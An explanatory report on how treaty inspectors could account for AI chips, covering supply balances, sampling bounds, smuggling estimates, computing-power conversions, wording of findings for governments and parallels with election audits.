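A gap could come from legally exempt chips rather than a hidden data center. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s, so owners could legally keep 30,000 H100s off the register in 1,875 separate clusters. Inspectors would have to estimate the number of exempt chips, perhaps from sales to small buyers, before calling the rest of the gap a violation.

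Chips are also harder to find when their owners spread them across many small sites. Scher and colleagues rate satellite images as very useful for finding a cluster equivalent to 10,000 H100s, somewhat useful at 1,000, and not useful at 100. Satellite images might therefore reveal a single building with 30,000 chips, but inspectors looking for the same number in 300 clusters of 100 would have to rely on sales records, informants and monitoring of the black market.

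### Counting each chip once

The declared stock of 1,000,000 includes the 6,000 chips that inspectors estimate are missing. If they subtract only the 994,000 declared chips they believe are present, the balance is 36,000 unaccounted chips, which already includes the missing 6,000. Adding the 6,000 again would count them twice and give 42,000.

An out-of-date list causes the opposite error. Suppose the state's list is a year old and still includes 4,500 chips that officials have certified as destroyed. The balance subtracts each of these chips twice, once as scrap and once as declared stock. The sample does not correct the mistake, because inspectors enter 0 for a missing chip when they have verified an innocent reason for its absence. The true gap is 34,500, and the total should be 40,500 instead of 36,000.

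Inspectors can avoid both errors by matching serial numbers across all the records and giving each chip one status at the cut-off time. They can use the same matching to decide what to do when a chip turns up somewhere else. In November 2026, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had used serial numbers to trace a rack of 72 Nvidia chips found in a Shanghai data center back to a Malaysian buyer (The Rakyat Post, *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*, 2026).

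If inspectors of the invented country learned of such a rack, they should add 72 to their total only if the chips are in neither the declared list nor the sales records, because the supply figure was then 72 too low. If the chips are on the declared list, the sample estimate already covers them on average. If they appear only in the sales records, they are already part of the gap.

A state could also add the 30,000 hidden chips to its declaration and falsely claim that they are at declared sites. The gap would fall to zero, and the number of missing declared chips would rise from 6,000 to 36,000. The true total would be the same, but inspectors would have to discover the 30,000 by sampling. If the state listed them all at one large site, inspectors would have only a 50% chance of visiting it.

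### How uncertain the total is

If the serial-number records are complete, the gap of 30,000 chips is an exact count. The total of 36,000 then has the same standard error as the sample estimate, about 4,094 chips, and any upper bound rises by 30,000. An upper bound that holds wherever the losses are must be at least 164,000 for declared chips, and therefore at least 194,000 for all chips.

If the supply figure is itself an estimate, its error has to be included. Suppose its standard error is 5,000 chips and the error is unrelated to the draw of sites. The variances add, so the standard error of the total is

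√(4,094² + 5,000²) ≈ 6,460.

This formula suits random errors, but a mistake in the records may push the whole supply figure in one direction. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates Nvidia's shipments from its revenue and typical prices. Its estimate for Nvidia's Blackwell generation is 2.54 million chips through October 2025, about 15% below the three million that Nvidia disclosed for sales outside China. Nvidia's slide showed six million because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.

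An error of 15% in the invented country's supply would be 157,500 chips, more than five times the gap. Even a 1% error would be 10,500 chips, about a third of the gap. Estimates based on revenue are useful for following the industry, but they are far too rough for this subtraction. The estimates by You and colleagues also do not subtract chips that owners have retired, as a balance must.

Inspectors can also use random checks to test the reports of exported and scrapped chips. If they follow up 300 of the 20,000 reports at random and find them all genuine, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on false reports at 1%, or 200, which is small compared with the gap.

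To set an upper bound on the total, inspectors should divide the permitted 5% risk of error between the records and the sample. Suppose they are 99% confident that the gap is no more than 40,000 chips, which leaves a 4% risk for the sample. The largest loss of declared chips with at least a 4% chance of going undetected comes from emptying three large, two medium and two small sites, which hold 172,000 chips. Adding the 40,000 makes the upper bound on the total at least 212,000. Adding the two limits is valid even if their errors are related, because the chance that at least one fails is no more than 1% + 4%.

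### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors use a similar balance for plants that handle uranium or plutonium. They calculate *material unaccounted for*, or MUF, over a fixed period:

MUF = starting inventory + receipts − shipments and other removals − ending inventory.

Much of this material is powder or liquid, so plant staff have to weigh and analyze it, and some of it sticks to pipes and equipment. MUF is therefore rarely zero even when nobody has stolen anything. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium in a year, and the measurements have a combined standard error of 1%, or 80 kg. A MUF of 40 kg would be well within normal error, even though it is five times the 8 kg that the IAEA uses as its planning figure for one weapon.

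Chips can be counted as whole items, as nuclear inspectors count sealed fuel assemblies. Measurement error therefore can't explain a gap of 30,000 chips, and even a gap of one chip means that either a record is wrong or a chip is unaccounted for. Inspectors do not need a statistical test to decide whether the gap is large enough to investigate. The uncertainty comes from false or incomplete paperwork, which a better measuring instrument would not fix.

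Scher and Thiergart would first locate the existing chips, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then keep them under watch. The first balance has to go back to the original sales, because a balance that starts from the first declaration can reveal only later losses. If the state had already hidden the 30,000 chips before that declaration, they would be in neither the starting inventory nor the later sales records, and every subsequent balance could come out at zero.

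### Estimates of chips smuggled to China

The best-known estimates of this kind of total are for chips smuggled to China. *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An *H100-equivalent* is the computing power of one H100 chip. The estimate covers chips physically moved into China, not those that Chinese customers rent abroad.

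Epoch AI estimated the amount in two ways. It first added up alleged diversions from indictments and news reports, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90% of that computing power. In the larger case, prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia equipment.

The other case resembles a balance for a single company. News reports said that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of 50,000 does not show where the chips went, so Epoch AI allowed for anywhere between zero and 50,000 having reached China.

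Epoch AI then lowered the total to account for allegations that might be false or overstated, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that authorities and journalists had detected about 25% of diverted computing power. The 90% interval for this share is 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note. A *Monte Carlo simulation*, which repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain inputs, produced a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

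The second calculation estimated sales on China's black market. Following an earlier CNAS model, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold in a year. For 2024 it assumed that there were between 38 and 150 sellers and that a typical seller sold between 204 and 12,000 chips. It then raised the result to include chips that buyers had imported directly, assuming that sellers handled about 82% of the total. The median estimate was about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

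Both calculations estimate the same total, because every smuggled chip has to leave legitimate channels and then reach a buyer. Adding them would count the chips twice, so Epoch AI averaged the simulated results, giving more weight to the diversion side. Averaging also narrowed the interval, raising its lower end to 290,000, compared with 180,000 and 230,000 in the separate calculations. The narrower interval would be reasonable if the two calculations' errors were independent, but some of the evidence overlaps. For example, Epoch AI acknowledges that a reported $1 billion of black-market sales may include some of the Supermicro servers. The interval may therefore be too narrow.

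The detection rate is used like an inclusion probability in a random sample. At a 25% rate, each detected chip represents four smuggled chips. At 10% it would represent ten, and at 80% it would represent 1.25. Chip inspectors set their inclusion probabilities before drawing the sample, but Epoch AI had to estimate its detection rate, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The known cases also weren't selected at random. Large schemes may be easier to detect than small ones, so the known cases may not resemble the unknown ones. The 90% interval expresses Epoch AI's beliefs about its inputs, and intervals built this way aren't guaranteed to contain the true number in 90% of repeated studies.

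The estimate's median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power, so a balance for China that counted only legal imports and domestic production would greatly understate the supply.

### Comparing trade records

Comparing two countries' trade records can reveal shipments that only one of them recorded. In September 2026, an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compared Malaysian and Chinese records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the pattern consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips smuggled through Malaysia.

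Smugglers have more reason to conceal a shipment from Malaysian officials, who may require an export permit, than to conceal it in China, where selling the chips is legal. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers falsely declared as electric components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026).

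The $3.2 billion difference is weaker evidence about the number of chips. As Tom's Hardware noted in 2025, customs codes do not separate AI servers from cheap laptops. The two countries may also differ in how they treat goods that only pass through a free-trade zone. If the whole difference were AI equipment at roughly $31,000 a chip, the price implied by the Supermicro case, it would represent about 100,000 chips. Inspectors could use such a discrepancy to decide which companies' serial-number records to request, but they should not enter it in the balance as a count.

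### From chips to computing power

The computing power of the 36,000 unaccounted chips depends on which models they are. Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents using their peak speed on calculations with 8-bit numbers. On this measure, an older A100 is equivalent to about 0.315 of an H100, and a newer B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, based on figures in Epoch AI's smuggling report. The 36,000 chips would be equivalent to about 11,400 H100s if they were all A100s, and about 90,000 if they were all B200s.

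Inspectors can convert the sample estimate by multiplying each missing chip's weight by its computing power before adding up. The 6,000 missing chips consist of an estimated 1,000 at large sites, 1,000 at medium sites and 4,000 at small ones. If these are B200s, H100s and A100s respectively, the total is

1,000 × 2.5 + 1,000 × 1 + 4,000 × 0.315 = 4,760 H100-equivalents.

If the A100s are at the large sites and the B200s at the small ones, the estimate is about 11,300 H100-equivalents. The standard error also has to be recalculated from the converted values. The small sites' contribution of about 3,900 chips would become roughly 9,750 H100-equivalents if every missing chip there were a B200.

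The balance needs a separate line for each model. Suppose a state leaves 10,000 B200s off its declaration and lists 10,000 A100s that do not exist. The overall balance is unchanged, but the B200 line shows a gap of 10,000 and the A100 line a surplus of 10,000.

Converting chip counts to H100-equivalents can also change the trend. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 169,000 chips into China in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025, an increase of about two thirds. In H100-equivalents, the estimate tripled from 159,000 to 480,000, because more of the chips were Blackwells.

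Converting a chip count into computing power adds uncertainty when the chip models are unknown. In January 2026, You and colleagues revised their estimates for Google's TPU chips, mainly by changing their assumptions about which versions Google had probably bought and when. The estimated number of chips rose by about 5%, but their estimated computing power rose by 36%.

Even when the chip models are known, the result depends on how inspectors define computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold. A government worried about AI agents could therefore underestimate the importance of missing newer chips if it looked only at H100-equivalents. Inspectors should publish the number of unaccounted chips of each model so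 that governments can use the conversion that suits their concern.

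## Wording the finding for governments

Many officials who read the inspectors' report will remember only one number from it. The summary should therefore put the assumptions behind that number right beside it. For the clean sample in the invented country, it could read:

> Inspectors visited 20 of the 150 declared sites, chosen at random, and checked 4,000 of the 1,000,000 declared chips. They found all 4,000 in place. At 95% confidence, no more than 164,000 declared chips are missing. The method gives too low a limit in at most 5% of random draws. The limit allows for the state having emptied whole sites, but it assumes that inspectors would always recognize an emptied site on a visit. If they recognized one only half the time, the limit would be at least 422,000. The limit does not cover chips that the state left off its declaration. Suppliers' records suggest that there are about 30,000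 of these.

For the sample that gave an estimate of 6,000, the summary could read:

Inspectors visited 20 of the 150 declared sites, chosen at random, and checked 4,000 of the 1,000,000 declared chips. They found 47 chips missing across three sites. Scaling this up to the whole country gives an estimate of 6,000 missing chips, with a standard error of about 4,100. At 95% confidence, at least 600 declared chips are missing, whatever the pattern of loss. The sample cannot rule out a loss of 164,000 or slightly more, because the state may have emptied sites that inspectors did not visit. If the unvisited sites resemble the visited ones, the 95% upper limit is about 19,000. These figures assume that inspectors correctly identified each chip they checked as present or missing. They exclude chips that the state did not declare, estimated at about 30,000 from suppliers' records.

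The pattern of loss is the worst item to leave out, because governments could then quote very different limits from the same clean sample. A government that wanted to close the matter could quote 750 chips, the limit for evenly spread losses, while one that wanted to keep it open could quote 164,000, the limit for another pattern.

Some readers will make the opposite mistake and conclude from the 164,000 that the inspection was worthless. A short table of what it would probably have caught may help:

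| What the state has taken | Chips lost | Chance that the sample is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the chips at every site | 10,000 | Practically zero |
| Everything at one medium site | 10,000 | 75% |
| Everything at one large site | 50,000 | 50% |
| Everything at three large sites | 150,000 | 8.3% |
| Everything at five large sites | 250,000 | 0.4% |

The sentence about undeclared chips also has to stay in. Baker reports that an early system of nuclear inspections focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones (*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, 2023). The IAEA now words its findings according to what it could verify. For 2024, it concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in 75 states. For 61 others with the same legal agreements, it concluded this only about declared material, because it was still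 evaluating whether they had undeclared material (Nuclear Engineering International, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*).

### What a confidence level does not mean

The sample gives an upper limit of 164,000 missing chips, using a method that works in 95% of repeated draws. "There is a 95% probability that no chips are missing" misstates both the limit and the meaning of the 95%. No sample of this size could rule out missing chips entirely. If exactly one chip were missing, at least 99% of draws would still be clean, because no chip has more than a 1/100 chance of selection.

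Journalists face the same difficulty with election audits. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution wrote that Georgia's audit verified the outcome "with at least a 95% statistical confidence level". This means that if the declared winner had lost, the audit would have had at most a 5% chance of missing the error. A reader could easily take it to mean that the declared winner has a 95% chance of being the real one. That chance may be much higher where voting machines are very reliable.

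"We found no evidence of diversion" is true after any clean sample, even a sample of one chip. A clean sample is evidence of *no* diversion only if the inspection would probably have found a diversion. If the state had emptied one medium site, the sample would still be clean 75% of the time, so a clean result is very weak evidence against that possibility, though it is very strong evidence against the theft of 1% of the chips at every site.

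Inspectors also need a separate phrase for places they could not check. According to the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, the IAEA could not draw any conclusion for 2025 about declared nuclear material at several Iranian facilities. "No conclusion" and "no evidence of diversion" can sound alike in a press release, but "no conclusion" means the inspectors have not done the work that would have produced evidence.

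Officials may also report what an inspection was designed to detect as though it were the result. CNAS proposed enough checks to have "90 percent confidence that smuggling had not occurred at a large scale". That takes 230 checks, which support a 90% limit of about 10,000 missing chips only if inspectors complete them all and find every chip in place. If they complete 180 and find nothing missing, the limit is about 12,700. If they complete all 230 and find one chip missing, it is about 16,800. Officials should calculate the published limit from the checks inspectors completed and what they found.

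### The Bayesian alternative

Governments usually want to know how likely it is that chips are missing. That probability comes from a *Bayesian* calculation, not a confidence limit. The calculation needs a *prior*, which is the probability the government assigns to each possible loss before seeing the result. The government multiplies each prior probability by the chance of a clean sample if that loss had occurred, then rescales the products to add up to 100%.

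Suppose two governments agree that the state has either taken nothing or emptied between one and five large sites. One government, an ally of the state, gives a 90% chance to no loss and 2% to each of the five possible diversions. The other, a rival, gives 50% to no loss and 10% to each diversion. Both then receive the same clean sample.

| Large sites emptied | Chance of a clean sample | Ally, before | Ally, after | Rival, before | Rival, after |
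|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% | 98.2% | 50% | 85.7% |
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 1.1% | 10% | 8.6% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 2% | 0.5% | 10% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 2% | 0.2% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 2.4% | 2% | 0.05% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 2% | 0.01% | 10% | 0.07% |

A government's 95% Bayesian limit is the smallest number N for which it is at least 95% sure that no more than N chips are missing. The ally's limit is zero, because it is now 98.2% sure that nothing is missing. The rival is 94.3% sure that the state emptied at most one large site and 98.1% sure that the state emptied at most two, so its limit is two sites' worth, or 100,000 chips.

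Neither prior is absurd, and the sample cannot show which is better. It divides the odds of a diversion by six for both governments, from 1 to 9 down to 1 to 54 for the ally, and from even odds down to 1 to 6 for the rival.

Election auditors have argued over this choice for years. *Bayesian Election Audits in One Page* (Malagon and Rivest, 2018) explains that a conventional audit limits the worst-case risk of missing a wrong outcome, while a Bayesian audit limits an average risk. The average risk can be low while the risk in a particular case is high. *Risk-Limiting Bayesian Polling Audits for Two Candidate Elections* (2019) warns that a Bayesian audit of a close election may stop while the true risk is still too large. The same is true of the chip limits. If the state has emptied one large site, the ally will report a limit of zero in half of all draws. If it has emptied three, the rival's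 limit of 100,000 will be too low in 8.3% of draws.

One compromise is to keep the prior but require more certainty. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) proves that, in a simple two-candidate contest, auditors can use any prior and still keep the worst-case risk below a chosen level by setting a strict enough threshold. In the chip example, the rival would have to use a 99% Bayesian limit and the ally a 99.9% one. Both limits would then be 150,000 chips, the contents of three large sites. The two governments would agree only because the stricter thresholds cancel the effect of their priors.

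The best argument for a Bayesian calculation is that it lets a government include evidence from outside the sample, such as intercepted messages or the inspected state's past conduct. Officials will combine the inspection results with their prior beliefs anyway, and writing those beliefs down makes them easier to challenge.

However, a joint finding by rival states should not rely on a prior. The inspected state would argue for the ally's prior and its accuser for the rival's, and the accuser might be unable to show its evidence without exposing a spy. An agreed prior would also reveal to the inspected state which diversions the inspectors considered unlikely. The joint report should therefore give the confidence limit and, for each kind of loss, the chance that inspectors would find nothing missing in the sample. Each government can then apply its own prior in private.

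### Choosing the loss that matters and the confidence level

Governments should agree on how large a loss would alarm them before inspectors draw the sample. CNAS chose 10,000 chips because that is roughly the number in a large training cluster. This was a compromise, since CNAS also said that ideally smugglers would get only "tens or hundreds" of chips into China a year. With a million chips on the register, a 90% chance of detecting a loss of 1,000 would take about 2,300 checks every six months. For a loss of 100, it would take about 23,000, or 46,000 a year, more than the 30,000 that CNAS's full-scale program could handle.

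Nuclear inspectors have a firmer starting point, the *significant quantity*, which is roughly the amount of material needed for one weapon. According to *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality*, their sampling plans aim to detect, with a required probability, the diversion of one significant quantity from a group of items.

AI chips have no minimum useful quantity. A developer with half as many chips can run them for twice as long, although CNAS notes that using fewer or older chips costs more. Chip models also differ in computing power. By Epoch AI's conversion, 4,000 B200s are equivalent to 10,000 H100s, so an agreement should set its threshold in computing power and translate it into a number of chips for each model.

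The threshold also needs a time period. The IAEA (2025) aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month. CNAS used six months for chips. A period much longer than a training run would let a state finish a model before inspectors noticed the loss.

A threshold of 10,000 would rule out the 20-site inspection, whose 95% limit is 16 times too high. To bring the limit below 10,000, inspectors would have to visit 74 sites (all ten large ones, 39 medium ones and 25 small ones) and make 200 checks at each. They could achieve the same limit with far fewer checks by drawing 299 serial numbers directly from the national list, though they would still visit about 74 sites on average.

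The confidence level changes the result considerably, though less than the pattern of loss does. A clean sample from the 20 sites gives an upper limit of about 124,000 unaccounted chips at 90% confidence, 164,000 at 95% and 225,000 at 99%. If governments chose the level after the inspection, each could pick the one that suited its case. Georgia's legislature avoids this problem in election audits by setting the largest permitted risk of error in law, at 6% for 2026 and 5% or less from 2028, according to Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws*.

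The right confidence level depends on how governments will use the finding. At 95% confidence, inspectors who report on 20 states a year could issue an average of one false limit a year if every state took as many chips as it could hope to hide. That may be tolerable if inspectors return every few months, but it is harder to accept if a single finding will decide whether a country may import another million chips.

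### Extending a sample after seeing the result

A government that dislikes the first result may ask inspectors to check more chips. If inspectors keep checking until the result looks acceptable, an ordinary confidence bound no longer has its stated confidence level.

Suppose inspectors draw serial numbers directly from the national list and want to certify, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 10,000 of the million chips are missing. With a fixed sample of 299, they can certify this if they find none missing. A fixed sample of 473 allows one missing chip, and a fixed sample of 628 allows two. Suppose also that exactly 10,000 chips are missing, so a certificate would be false. If inspectors start with 299 checks and extend to 473 and then 628 each time they fail, they have a 4.95% chance of passing at the first attempt, a further 2.60% at the second and 1.79% at the third. The total risk of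 a false certificate is about 9.3%, nearly double the stated 5%, and more extensions would raise it further.

Inspectors can safely extend a sample that has stayed clean, provided that they draw the new chips at random and report any that are missing. The limit from a clean sample falls below the true loss only if the sample stays clean for long enough, which happens in at most 5% of draws. That error rate can exceed 5% if inspectors find a missing chip and keep checking in the hope of lowering the limit.

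Inspectors can allow for extensions by setting the rule in advance. If they plan exactly three looks at the data, they can give each a third of the 5% risk. The imaginary gambler from the financial-audit method gives them more freedom. Here the gambler bets against the claim that 1% of the chips are missing. Under one possible rule, each chip found in place adds 0.8% to the gambler's money, and each missing chip takes away 79.2%. If 1% of chips really are missing, the bet is fair, because

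0.99 × 1.008 + 0.01 × 0.208 = 1.

Inspectors can issue the certificate as soon as the gambler's $1 has grown to $20, however often they have extended the sample.

| Missing chips found | Checks needed with a fixed sample | Checks needed under the betting rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 376 |
| 1 | 473 | 575 |
| 2 | 628 | 773 |

Keeping the option to continue checking requires roughly a quarter more checks. *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (2026) uses the same kind of threshold, accepting the result once the evidence exceeds one divided by the permitted risk.

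### Election audits as a precedent

American states already use rules of this kind. In a *risk-limiting audit*, officials examine randomly chosen paper ballots by hand to check the machine count. The *risk limit* caps the chance that a wrong outcome becomes official, as *Bayesian Audits Are Average But Risk-Limiting Audits are Above Average* (2020) explains. According to Verified Voting's *Audit Laws*, if the first sample in a Colorado audit does not meet the limit, the secretary of state randomly selects more ballots until the audit meets the limit or becomes a full hand count.

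Under the method in *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020), election auditors start by assuming that the reported outcome is wrong, and may stop before a full count only once the evidence has rejected every way it could be wrong. Chip inspectors would similarly start by assuming that at least 10,000 chips are missing, and certify that fewer are missing only when the sample rules this out.

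Closer results take more work to confirm. In November 2026, Georgia's officials checked 20 contests by hand-counting 600 batches with about 1.05 million ballots, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). In the 2020 presidential contest, the margin was 0.3%, and the audit required a full count of just over five million ballots, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020). Similarly, if a country were missing 9,900 chips, inspectors might have to check most of its stock to show that the loss was below 10,000.

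Few governments would agree to a full count of a million chips, so a treaty should set a maximum number of checks. Inspectors who reach it without a certificate should report their upper limit on the number of unaccounted chips, which is not a finding of guilt. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) points out that an election audit cannot reject a correct outcome, because auditors must examine every vote before rejecting any outcome. Chip inspectors who stop early have no such protection against a false finding, so a government that wants to make an accusation needs a lower bound on the number of unaccounted chips.

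Rival states could also adopt the public random draw used in election audits. In Pennsylvania, ten officials took turns rolling ten-sided dice on a livestream to produce a 20-digit number that determines which batches of ballots counties will count (Pennsylvania Department of State, *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election*, 2026). Colorado publishes its number and its software code so that anyone can repeat the selection (Colorado Secretary of State, *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election*, 2025). If each state rolled half of the dice, neither could rig the draw.

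Chip inspectors should not publish the random number before their visits, because the state could use it to work out which sites they will inspect. They should also roll a new number for each extension, since publishing a reused number after the first round would reveal the sites for the second. Even then, the first result will tell the state that an extension is likely, and it can start filling gaps before inspectors return. Inspectors would therefore need seals or guards at all unvisited sites from the day of the first draw, just as election officials can keep ballots in sealed containers between rounds. Otherwise, they would have to treat the extension as a new inspection with its own cut-off time.
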